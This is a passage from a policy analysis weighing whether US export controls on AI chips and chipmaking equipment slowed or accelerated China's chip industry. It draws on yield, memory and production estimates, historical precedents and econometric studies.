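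Triolo's own evidence suggests that coordination has been fairly poor. SMIC gave most of its advanced capacity to Huawei under pressure from the central government, leaving less for other Chinese designers of AI chips. Huawei is building rival factories in Shenzhen and Dongguan, and the rest of the industry resents it for taking their engineers. The ministry behind the Big Fund thinks Huawei has too much influence. The controls gave these firms a common problem but also helped split the industry into one group around Huawei and another around SMIC.

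### Money and engineers

CSIS estimates that China has put $150 billion of public money into chips since 2014. The third round of the Big Fund has been slow to pay out because officials became cautious after corruption scandals. In late 2025 the government added a venture capital fund for chips, AI and similar fields. Officials hope the fund will attract up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) and invest it over fifteen to twenty years.

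Private investors have also put money into Chinese chipmaking. Three Chinese designers of AI chips, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren, sold shares to the public in late 2025 and early 2026. CXMT, China's main maker of the working memory used in computers, planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan. The United States had cut CXMT off from American equipment at the start of 2025, so none of the money would go to American equipment makers.

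However, investors were also buying because AI data centres had caused a worldwide shortage of memory, and CXMT was selling more chips at higher prices. *China's chip equipment sector faces earnings scrutiny amid soaring stock prices* (Liu, 2026) connects the rise in toolmakers' shares to the same boom. CXMT would have found it easy to raise money in such a market even without American controls, which mattered more for where it could spend the money.

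The evidence on engineers is weaker. Former ASML employees helped build China's EUV prototype, and Huawei has recruited aggressively for its factories. But an engineer who moves from SMIC to Huawei does not add to China's supply of engineers, and Chinese firms were already hiring abroad before the controls. The October 2022 rules also deprived SMIC of American advice, though it still received advice from other foreigners.

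### Where Chinese production stands

Chinese machines made up 35 per cent of those installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25 per cent in 2024, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). This is the most commonly cited figure for Chinese progress. CSIS gives the same percentages as shares of the market, compares them with 10 to 15 per cent before the controls, and notes that China beat its own target of 30 per cent.

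Chinese suppliers' share of sales has not yet reached 30 per cent. Lee (2026), in a Korean article on Chinese-made chip equipment, puts it at about 23 per cent, compared with 35 per cent of installed machines. If both figures cover the same purchases, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Chinese firms are winning many of the cheaper orders, while the most expensive machines still come from abroad. Lee also mentions a worldwide equipment shortage, which has sent Chinese buyers to local suppliers for reasons unrelated to the controls.

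Chinese toolmakers still hold a small share of the world market. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), by Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, puts their 2025 share at 10.2 per cent for etching and cleaning machines, 9.8 per cent for machines that deposit thin films, and 0.2 per cent for lithography. But their share of film-deposition machines rose by 2.4 percentage points in one year, one of the five largest gains by any country in front-end equipment.

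SMIC's progress depends on machines it bought from ASML. Triolo estimated that by early 2026 it had enough of them to reach about 70,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below, split evenly between two factories in Shanghai. One of them had probably reached its full 35,000 in 2025. He thought Huawei's factories and the contract chipmaker Hua Hong could bring the national total close to 100,000 a month by the end of 2026. A trade publication reported in December 2025 that SMIC was producing 5-nanometre-class chips in volume, but Triolo was not convinced, and some people in the industry suspected TSMC had made those chips for a middleman.

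Wafer capacity is a poor guide to AI chip output because so many of the chips are faulty. Triolo cites a calculation that 100,000 wafers with 30 good chips each would give three million AI chips a year. That is only one month's production at the capacity he projects for the end of 2026, so the annual figure could in principle be far higher. But he reports that SMIC gets fewer than ten good Ascend chips (Huawei's AI processors) from a wafer with room for about sixty. At that rate, 100,000 wafers would yield fewer than a million chips. SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone processors in the same factories.

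Other Chinese designers are also selling AI chips in quantity. CSIS reports that Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which CSIS compares to Nvidia's H20, and that at least nine Chinese firms have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips. TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would have half of the Chinese AI chip market in 2026. The controls would raise that share even if Chinese output had not grown, because they reduce the number of American chips sold in China.

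High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been harder for Chinese firms to make. In February 2026 Huawei was still using a stockpile from South Korea. CXMT, the only Chinese firm with a well-documented route to volume production, planned to open a plant in Shanghai for stacking the memory by late 2026. Triolo expected CXMT to make mostly HBM2 and HBM2E that year, with a little HBM3, a generation or more behind the best foreign products. He also expected Huawei to introduce memory of its own design by late 2026, and Chinese production to increase sharply by early 2027.

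SMEE said in November 2026 that Chinese suppliers provide over 90 per cent of the key components in its lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers, and that the machines are entering volume production (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). A machine made with Chinese components is not necessarily accurate enough for advanced chips. Triolo's working assumption was that domestic immersion machines would reach mass production in mid-to-late 2027. According to the report from Shanghai, one company started in July 2026, about a year earlier.

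### Supercomputers and satellites

People who expected the controls to backfire often point to two earlier cases. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors to Chinese supercomputing centres, including the one that ran Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, became the fastest, using processors designed in China. It ran the standard test at 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations a second), nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2.

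The order of events is misleading, because sixteen months is too short to design a processor and build a supercomputer with 41,000 of them. Chinese engineers had been developing the Sunway processors for years, and an earlier generation had powered a large machine in 2011. The American refusal may have brought the project more money and attention, but did not start it. The Sunway chip also had slow access to memory. On a test that moves more data around, the machine reached only about 0.3 per cent of its theoretical speed.

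Tianhe-2 is a better test, since it lost its supplier. Its operators had planned to upgrade it with newer Intel chips in 2015. They instead replaced the old ones with a Chinese design, and the upgraded machine appeared in the world rankings in 2018 at 61 petaflops. The ban delayed the project by two or three years and gave China another processor of its own. A government can accept such a chip for a single prestigious computer, whatever it costs to make, but an AI company that needs hundreds of thousands of chips has to consider the price and how many come out of the factory working.

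The satellite case concerns allies more than China. American satellite makers had shared technical information with China while investigating failed launches of Chinese rockets. In response, the United States began treating commercial satellites and their parts as munitions in March 1999. A European satellite with controlled American parts needed American permission to fly on a Chinese rocket, and in practice could not get it. The French company Alcatel, whose space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, designed satellites without those parts, and China launched several of them, starting in the mid-2000s.

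American satellite makers lost market share after 1999, and their industry blamed the controls. But the telecommunications crash of 2000 and 2001 also left fewer orders to compete for, a strong dollar made American satellites expensive, and European governments had long wanted a space industry of their own. Thales Alenia advertised satellites free of parts covered by the controls, but American officials found that some of the parts did fall under the rules, and by 2013 the company had given up the product line. Congress had by then decided to loosen the controls, and most commercial satellites came off the munitions list in 2014.

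CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* generalises from such experience that controls lead other countries to find substitutes, and that American firms often lose their market share for good. The chip trade offers some support for this. Klement's *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (2026) summarises a study for the European Commission, which finds that US chip exports to China have fallen by 22 to 36 per cent since 2020 while other countries have sold more. In August 2026 the US-China Business Council surveyed its members about delayed export licences, and 82 per cent of the firms said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order, according to Imran Khalid's *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026). These firms want their licences sooner, so they had some reason to stress the competition.

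Another precedent is China's development of missiles and nuclear weapons in the 1960s, after the Soviet Union withdrew its help. It shows that China can finish a difficult project without foreign suppliers, which few people doubt, but not that it can compete with TSMC on cost. Soviet engineers had taught their Chinese colleagues a good deal before they left, and Chinese leaders did not have to sell the weapons at a profit.

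### A forecast from September 2022

Three weeks before the controls of October 2022, Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher warned in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) against restricting older chipmaking machines. They used "self-defeating" to mean that the controls would hurt American toolmakers without doing much damage to China. They mentioned the theory that controls could spur a Chinese breakthrough but were sceptical of it, because after years of subsidies China still had less than one per cent of the world's chip design software, tools and materials.

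They underestimated what Chinese firms could do. SMIC had just produced its first 7-nanometre chips, and they thought this breakthrough might well be its last. A year later SMIC was making a much more complex 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's phone. They also underestimated Chinese toolmakers, at least outside lithography.

Their warning about American companies was half right. They feared that toolmakers would lose revenue and cut research, and noted that a ban could affect 25 to 30 per cent of sales at Applied Materials, one of the largest. But in a 2025 study, CSIS found that many American toolmakers were still selling more to China each year because the market was growing so fast. The companies said their sales would have grown much more if Chinese factories had not been replacing American machines.

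They also doubted that Japan and the Netherlands would accept new restrictions, but both did within a year, though with gaps. They were right that the existing ban on EUV machines was effective, and they wanted to keep it. Four years later, China still has no EUV machine in commercial production. Following their advice would have meant keeping the tightest control on the machine that China has found hardest to copy, while still selling the ones that Naura and AMEC have since learned to replace. That may have been the better policy, but it would have made it easier for SMIC to buy equipment for its 7-nanometre factories.

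### Who gains from the argument

Nvidia would gain a great deal if Washington accepted that the controls had backfired. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a "failure" in May 2025, when they were costing his company billions of dollars in sales. Triolo defends Huang, arguing that Nvidia needs the revenue for research and that its leaders think many years ahead. Both points may be true, but they would also be true of a company that simply wanted to sell more chips. American toolmakers have the same interest, and Triolo expected them to lobby in 2026 for looser rules on memory equipment.

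Huawei's interests are more complicated. Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, predicted in March 2023 that China's chip industry would be reborn under sanctions. A story of triumph over American pressure helps Huawei keep its privileged position at home, and Chinese state media told that story enthusiastically when the Mate 60 Pro appeared. But if Americans believed it and lifted the controls, Huawei would have to compete with Nvidia again. Some claims about its progress are also poorly sourced. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, supposedly promised 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028, but the figure comes from an unconfirmed summary that circulated online after a meeting with President Xi.

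Triolo relies heavily on unnamed people in the industry. He writes that none of them has a policy agenda, but readers cannot check this. Chinese toolmakers also have good commercial reasons to sound confident. Triolo accuses the research firm SemiAnalysis of playing down Chinese abilities because it has a stake in showing that the controls work.

The Chinese government's conduct is harder to dismiss as publicity. It complains about American controls, yet it discourages its companies from buying the chips that the United States has agreed to sell. This slows Chinese AI developers in the short run, and the government would hardly accept that unless it believed that imports held back its own chipmakers. It may also fear hidden functions in American chips or another sudden ban, though only the fear of a ban would be a result of the controls.

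## The case that the controls slowed China more than they spurred it

Even if China makes more chips because of the US controls, it could still have less computing power than it would have had by buying American chips. Defenders of the controls can therefore accept that Chinese toolmakers have won new customers and still think the policy has worked.

They argue that Chinese firms cannot yet make up for the lost imports. Chinese factories lack EUV machines, so they make weaker processors and have to throw more of them away. Huawei also lacks enough high-bandwidth memory to turn all of its working processors into finished AI chips.

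### Making advanced chips without EUV machines

Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* gives the wavelength as 193 nanometres for SMIC's DUV machines and 13.5 for EUV machines. In one exposure, the best DUV machines can print parallel lines as close as about 80 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre. The finest wires in SMIC's newest chips are less than half that distance apart, so SMIC has to multiply the lines after printing them.

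1. The lithography machine prints a row of lines 80 nanometres apart.
2. Other machines coat the sides of each line with a thin film and then remove the line itself. Two thin walls now stand where each line was, 40 nanometres apart.
3. If that is still too coarse, the factory repeats the second step on the walls and gets four lines for each one it printed.
4. The lithography machine prints again to cut the lines into separate wires. Each new print has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres.

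Every extra patterning step takes time and adds another chance of a fault. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor that SMIC had made with its latest process, N+3, and compared it with a chip from TSMC's N6, an older process that uses some EUV. SMIC's chip had 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 108 million. But its finest wires were 32.5 nanometres apart, which requires quadruple patterning, while TSMC's were about 40 nanometres apart and needed only double patterning.

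SMIC has therefore matched the density of an old TSMC process using a harder method. The chip also uses a lot of power. Huawei's fastest core drew 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores did 20 per cent more work on 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of that difference to Huawei's core designs, so SMIC's lack of EUV machines doesn't explain all of it.

Faults ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips are bigger. If faults fall at random on a wafer, with D faults per square millimetre, the share of chips of area A with no faults is e^(−D×A). In an example from the research group Epoch AI, 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same fault density, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work.

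The same formula may explain why Huawei changed its design. Its best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 joins two of about 400. At that density of faults, the share of working pieces would rise from 18 to 35 per cent. The 18 per cent is close to Triolo's report of fewer than ten good Ascend chips from a wafer with room for sixty. But the smaller pieces do less computing, and by the usual measure of processing performance the 950 is weaker than the chip it replaces.

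TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 works for phones but will not be viable for large AI chips. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), published two months later, gives a more optimistic assessment of AI chips made from smaller pieces joined in one package, which is Huawei's approach.

The cost figures are older and less reliable. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeats a claim from unnamed industry sources that SMIC's 5-nanometre wafers cost up to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and yield a third as many good chips. Together those figures would make each working chip up to about four and a half times as expensive. Engineers quoted by Asia Times also thought making such chips without EUV could cost several times as much. The Chinese government may be willing to pay that for a while, but every spoiled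 wafer also uses up time on machines that SMIC cannot easily replace.

SMIC's next process will probably be harder still. Ahmad and Wagner think it could reach the density of TSMC's N5, which went into production in 2020, but only by using the fourfold method on more layers. They find each necessary change plausible but expect making them all together to take longer than the last step did.

### How memory limits the number of AI chips

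Memory supply currently limits Huawei's chip output more than SMIC's yields do. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory, but expected it to make about 300,000.

Huawei has done much better than that, mostly by using other memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026.

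| Chip | Source of its memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The forecast by Patel and colleagues was about right for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, but they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei found a use for it in processing users' questions. At that stage, a model does many calculations for each piece of data it fetches, so slow memory does less harm. To generate the answer, the model has to fetch its stored parameters again and again. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first job and keeps the scarce fast memory for the 950DT, which does the second.

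Even the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 no Chinese company was yet making such memory in volume, and that Huawei was shipping chips without naming its supplier. CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type, by the end of the year. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that only 20 to 30 per cent of its output works, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation.

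As memory ran short, Huawei raised the price of its 950DT chip by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 did 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 would do more than six times as much. The controls are only part of the reason for the increase, because memory is short everywhere and even Nvidia is considering using less of it in a coming chip. But Nvidia can buy from all three big producers, while Chinese firms pay several times the normal price through unofficial channels.

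### How Huawei compares with Nvidia

Computing power depends on how many chips a company makes and how much each can do. Huawei is behind Nvidia on both. The Ascend 950 has about half the processing speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and about a seventh of the B300's. The gap is smaller for memory, which the 950DT version can read half as fast as the B300 can.

Epoch AI converts each chip into the number of H100s that would do the same work. On this measure, Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s.

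Other estimates are similar or lower. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire uses the two companies' published plans to make a main forecast and one that is deliberately generous to Huawei. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* counts only Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all its American competitors.

| Estimate | Huawei's AI chips | Nvidia's AI chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of its rivals' |
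|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Under 4% |
| McGuire, main forecast for 2026 | 1 million | 6.75 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, generous forecast for 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| Perry World House | 750,000 (newest only) | Not given | Under 1% |

These estimates are less independent than they look. Epoch AI builds its figures for past Huawei production from other analysts' estimates, and its forecasts of Chinese memory rely on SemiAnalysis, where Patel and his colleagues work. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, so he has some stake in the controls' success. But Huawei would have to produce five times what Epoch AI estimates to reach even a fifth of Nvidia's output, and none of these sources suggests an error of that size.

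These figures all reflect the chips' theoretical performance. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably spend more of their time idle. Huawei tries to compensate by linking far more chips into one system, up to 8,192 compared with Nvidia's 72. Epoch AI thinks this is where Huawei competes best. But distant chips in such a large system have to share connections, and Huawei hasn't published the data needed to judge how well the system works.

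### What China lost

To show that the controls left China worse off, one has to estimate how many chips Chinese companies would have bought under open trade, not just compare Huawei with Nvidia. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. If Chinese buyers had received only a tenth of its 2026 output, they would have had the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s from Nvidia alone.

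If Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese production, as Epoch AI assumes, its 880,000 implies a national total of about 1.1 million. So even if Chinese firms would have made no AI chips under open trade, an assumption that is implausible and favours the backfire argument, China would still have lost more than it gained in 2026. This is the best argument that the controls slowed China, because it doesn't depend on how much of Huawei's growth they caused.

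The calculation assumes that the Chinese government would have allowed the imports. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. The United States has been willing to license some sales, so part of that fall is Beijing's choice. McGuire thought in December 2025 that China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. China has since discouraged purchases of the much better H200 too, which makes that explanation less convincing. If Beijing would have blocked imports anyway to protect Huawei, the controls slowed China less than the calculation suggests.

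Smuggling also reduces the loss, but probably not enough to reverse it. In one case reported by CSIS, Singapore charged three men over $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips. At $40,000 a chip, that is fewer than 10,000 chips, so China would need many such schemes to recover the equivalent of a million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory adds perhaps 80,000 Ascend chips in 2026, but calls this estimate highly speculative.

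Rented computing power may matter more. Until November 2026 the United States let Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign data centres, and a comparison of Huawei's output with Nvidia's leaves those chips out. Chinese AI developers therefore lost less to the controls than the comparison suggests. From 2027 they could lose more if the new rule on data centres works.

### Controls on chips and controls on equipment

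Banning Nvidia's best chips immediately takes computing power away from Chinese AI companies, but it also gives Huawei their business. Banning equipment and memory limits how much of that business Huawei can serve. If the United States had banned only chips, Huawei could have bought EUV machines and Korean memory and filled the gap fairly quickly. McGuire attributes the low limit on Huawei's production mainly to the equipment restrictions.

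Equipment is also easier to control than chips. CSIS points out that chips are small and that factories make them by the million, while chipmaking machines are heavy and difficult to transport, install and maintain. A stolen lithography machine is not much use without engineers to keep it running. High-bandwidth memory limits production as equipment does, but it is small enough to smuggle.

Washington can reverse a chip ban with a single decision. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the latest rule change cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. McGuire estimates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. Lifting an equipment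 ban would help China more slowly, because its factories would need years to install the machines and learn to use them well.

Some people who think the controls backfired would therefore sell chips to China but withhold the machines that make them. Chinese firms would then have less reason to buy from Huawei, and Huawei would be no better able to make chips. But China would get the computing power that the chip controls are meant to deny it.

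### Solar panels and electric cars

China has come to lead industries in which the United States imposed no export controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, gives solar cells and electric cars as examples. Foreign firms could freely sell China the equipment for making solar cells, yet Chinese companies, including the chip toolmaker Naura, now dominate both the cells and the equipment. When Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai, it trained local suppliers until they provided more than 95 per cent of its parts. Those suppliers now serve Tesla's Chinese competitors, which have reportedly hired most of Tesla's early Chinese employees.

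If Chinese firms can replace foreign suppliers without any controls, the rise of Naura and AMEC under the controls is weak evidence that the controls caused it. The examples also suggest that open trade can speed up localization. The October 2022 controls stopped much of the help that American toolmakers had been giving Chinese chipmakers. The toolmakers had trained the chipmakers to use their machines, and industry sources told CSIS that they had sometimes done contract research on advanced processes for them.

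Allen also found that eight large Chinese toolmakers were increasing their research spending very quickly before the controls, and that this growth slowed somewhat after 2021. He suggests, as one plausible reading, that the 2018 to 2020 controls made China more eager to replace foreign machines without making it harder to get foreign help, and that the 2022 and 2023 controls then cut off that help. Another is that Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines and needed local ones less for a while.

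The study also gives better evidence of China's original intentions than Made in China 2025 itself. A technical roadmap for the plan, published in September 2015, called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. So at least three years before the Dutch refused it an EUV machine, China had set a goal of replacing ASML, though most of the money went into factories at first.

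However, solar cells and electric cars show only that China doesn't always need controls to succeed. The controls could still have helped in chip equipment, where Chinese customers had resisted local products. Years of subsidies had won Chinese toolmakers only a tiny share of that market. Allen answers that chip equipment is much more complicated than solar equipment and so takes longer to master. That is surely part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for YMTC's decision to set 800 people to work replacing American machines in 2019, which Allen himself attributes to fear of future controls. He accepts that the controls increased China's desire for its own machines and denies only that desire is enough to produce them.

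He ends by imagining that the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines. China, he argues, would buy them, copy them and keep supporting its own shipyards, so the sales would hardly preserve America's lead. The comparison works well against the idea that China would give up its ambitions if it could buy what it wanted. It is less apt for private Chinese chipmakers, which need to make a profit and have often preferred better foreign machines to domestic ones.

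### Stockpiles, delays and gaps between allies

Some analysts think China adapted as well as it did because the controls came late and had loopholes. They see China's successes from 2023 to 2025 as better evidence of poor enforcement than of the effects of denial.

The memory controls are the clearest example. The United States announced them on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent China seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory between those dates. At eight stacks a chip, that is enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than all the Ascend chips they expected Huawei to ship in 2025. In total, Chinese buyers acquired about 13 million foreign stacks.

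Huawei also used a shell company to get TSMC to make more than 2.9 million processor dies for its Ascend chips, in breach of the controls. Epoch AI cites a teardown of an Ascend 910C that found a processor from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Taiwanese and Korean factories were therefore responsible for much of China's apparent progress in AI chips in 2024 and 2025.

China's rush to buy equipment before the Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 was part of a pattern. Patel and colleagues write that the two countries often matched new American rules six months late or not at all. In July 2024 the heads of two Dutch equipment makers, ASML and ASM, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought. CXMT, which expected to face restrictions itself, also stockpiled tools that year.

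Allen argues that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. The order of events supports him because, in Van Evera's terms, the United States provoked China well before it constrained it. The ZTE ban frightened Chinese companies in 2018, but the United States didn't restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China as a whole until 2022. For those four years, Chinese firms had a strong reason to prepare and could still buy most of what they needed.

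CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, partly to failures in earlier export controls, but also says that controls can at best slow China down.

The argument from weak enforcement becomes impossible to disprove if Chinese shortages are taken as evidence that the controls work and Chinese successes only as evidence that they should have been stricter. Any realistic policy would have had some of these gaps, because allied governments consider their own companies' interests and officials usually give firms time to comply with complicated rules. But the United States could have avoided others, such as the month's notice on memory, with little downside.

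### Why the shortage may not last

Those who think the controls sped China up reply that shortages in 2026 are weak evidence about 2030. Memory is Huawei's worst problem, but it is also where Chinese output is growing fastest. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes CXMT's first small batches of HBM3E as a milestone that could ease the shortage. The yield of 20 to 30 per cent is poor, but chipmakers usually improve yields once they produce in volume. In its paper on the limits of chip controls, CSIS calls them at best a "short-term palliative".

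The American controls may also have less effect on Huawei's next method of improving its processors, which is to stack two layers of circuits. Stacking would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing, and most of the machines for bonding the layers are outside the controls. Huawei reports that its first partly stacked phone chip, in 2026, had 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre and used 41 per cent less power. It doesn't plan a stacked Ascend chip until 2030, partly because larger chips have more faults and give off far more heat.

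Huawei's software could improve the way Naura's machines did. Chinese AI developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to run their models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and as they do, they find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI considers this process plausible but thinks it has barely begun.

Hutcheson (2025), in *Huawei announces 5nm*, projected that Huawei would catch up with the West by 2031 if it kept gaining a quarter of a year with each new generation of chips. Huawei had reached 5 nanometres a quarter earlier than he had predicted in 2023. But the projection assumes a steady pace, and the teardown of SMIC's N+3 suggests that each generation without EUV will be harder than the last. A Chinese EUV machine used in volume production before 2030 would change this, though few forecasters expect one.

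Even with more memory, Huawei would still have weaker processors than Nvidia. Nvidia will also keep improving, and under open trade Chinese companies would have bought its improved chips, so Huawei has to do more each year just to replace what China would have imported. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 is 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's likely output in 2028. The modest assumption earlier was that China would have imported a tenth of Nvidia's output. Huawei's output in 2030 would exceed that share only if Nvidia grew little between 2028 and 2030.

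## What China would have done without the controls

Both sides accept most of the facts about Chinese chipmaking in 2026, but they disagree about what would have happened had the United States never adopted the controls. Researchers can estimate parts of the answer by comparing Chinese firms that were subject to American restrictions with similar firms that were not. Since 2025 Washington has also provided a rough experiment by offering China some of the chips again.

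### Two paths with invented numbers

Suppose China imports 100 units of computing power a year under open trade. It also makes 10 units of its own in year zero, and its output grows by 20 per cent a year. Under controls it imports only 20 units a year, but its own output grows from the same 10 units by 50 per cent a year.

| Year | Supply that year, open trade | Supply that year, controls | Total so far, open trade | Total so far, controls |
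|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 30 | 110 | 30 |
| 3 | 117 | 54 | 454 | 161 |
| 5 | 125 | 96 | 699 | 328 |
| 6 | 130 | 134 | 829 | 462 |
| 8 | 143 | 276 | 1,108 | 929 |
| 9 | 152 | 404 | 1,260 | 1,333 |

China's yearly chip supply under controls overtakes its yearly supply under open trade in year six, but its accumulated total doesn't overtake the open-trade total until year nine. At the end of year five, the accumulated total under controls is 371 units behind, or about three years' supply under open trade. The accumulated total matters because chips bought in earlier years are still useful, though they don't last forever. If every chip lasted four years, the stock in use under controls would overtake the open-trade stock in year eight.

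Counting from October 2022, 2026 is year four, when China gets 71 units under controls and would have got 121 under open trade. A Chinese shortage in 2026 is therefore to be expected even if the controls are going to backfire badly.

If the controls raise the growth of Chinese output by less, China takes much longer to catch up.

| Yearly growth of Chinese output under controls | Yearly supply overtakes | Accumulated total overtakes |
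|---|---|---|
| 50% | Year 6 | Year 9 |
| 40% | Year 8 | Year 11 |
| 30% | Year 11 | Year 15 |
| 25% | Year 14 | Year 20 |
| 20% | Never | Never |

This table holds the open-trade path fixed, but nobody can observe that path. If output under controls grows by 50 per cent a year, and would have grown by 40 per cent without them, as it might have if chips had developed as solar panels did, the dates move to years eight and eleven. If it would have grown by 50 per cent anyway, China never catches up with the open-trade path, even though its output under controls is the same in both cases.

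Imports would probably have grown too under open trade. If they had risen by 20 per cent a year, while the controls held them at 20 units, yearly supply under the controls would overtake that under open trade in year eleven, and cumulative supply would do so in year fourteen. Growth of 50 per cent a year may also not last. Over nine years it would multiply output by 38, which would be hard for an industry that still has no EUV machines in commercial use.

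The argument therefore depends mainly on how much faster Chinese output grows because of the controls and how many chips China would have bought without them. Most of the statistical studies provide evidence on the first question.

### A rule from 2007 that covered some goods and spared others

The clearest evidence that controls stimulate Chinese innovation comes from a much older and milder rule. In 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were going to a military user in China. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but the Bureau dropped 18 after companies objected, leaving 59.

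In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods before 2007 with a control group that had imported only the dropped products. They followed about 10,400 firms in all to 2013. This method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than the other, so anything that affects both equally cancels out.

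The firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison group. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so they replaced only part of the lost American supply from other countries. Their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent, with private firms accounting for most of the increase. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies, but they started from almost none, and the increase was about one extra application a year for every fourteen suppliers.

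The result for research spending is weaker than the one for patents. When Liu and colleagues matched each firm with a close counterpart, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, while the increase in patents was. In choosing which goods to spare, the bureau also considered how useful each product was to the military and whether China could buy it elsewhere, and either factor could affect how much an importer had to gain from research.

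Another problem with the supplier result is that the tax invoices showing who sold to whom begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. Some of those suppliers may have won their customers because they had already become more innovative, in which case the study would partly have selected suppliers for the innovation it was trying to explain.

More patents also don't necessarily mean more production. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent relative to the comparison group. This resembles the early years of the controlled path in the example, when firms put in more effort with fewer resources. Very crudely, if 41 per cent more patents made output grow 41 per cent faster, it would grow at about 28 per cent a year instead of 20. China's yearly supply would then overtake what it would have been without the controls in about year twelve, and its cumulative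 supply would do so in about year seventeen. The 2007 study is good evidence that controls spur innovation, but an effect of that size would still leave China worse off for more than a decade.

### Why studies of the Entity List disagree

Research on the Entity List is closer to the present dispute, but its results conflict. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compares 182 designated Chinese firms in a global patent database with firms in the same sectors that had similar patent histories, using data on about 28,000 firms from 2006 to 2021. Designation cut firms' patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent after adjusting for how often later patents cited them.

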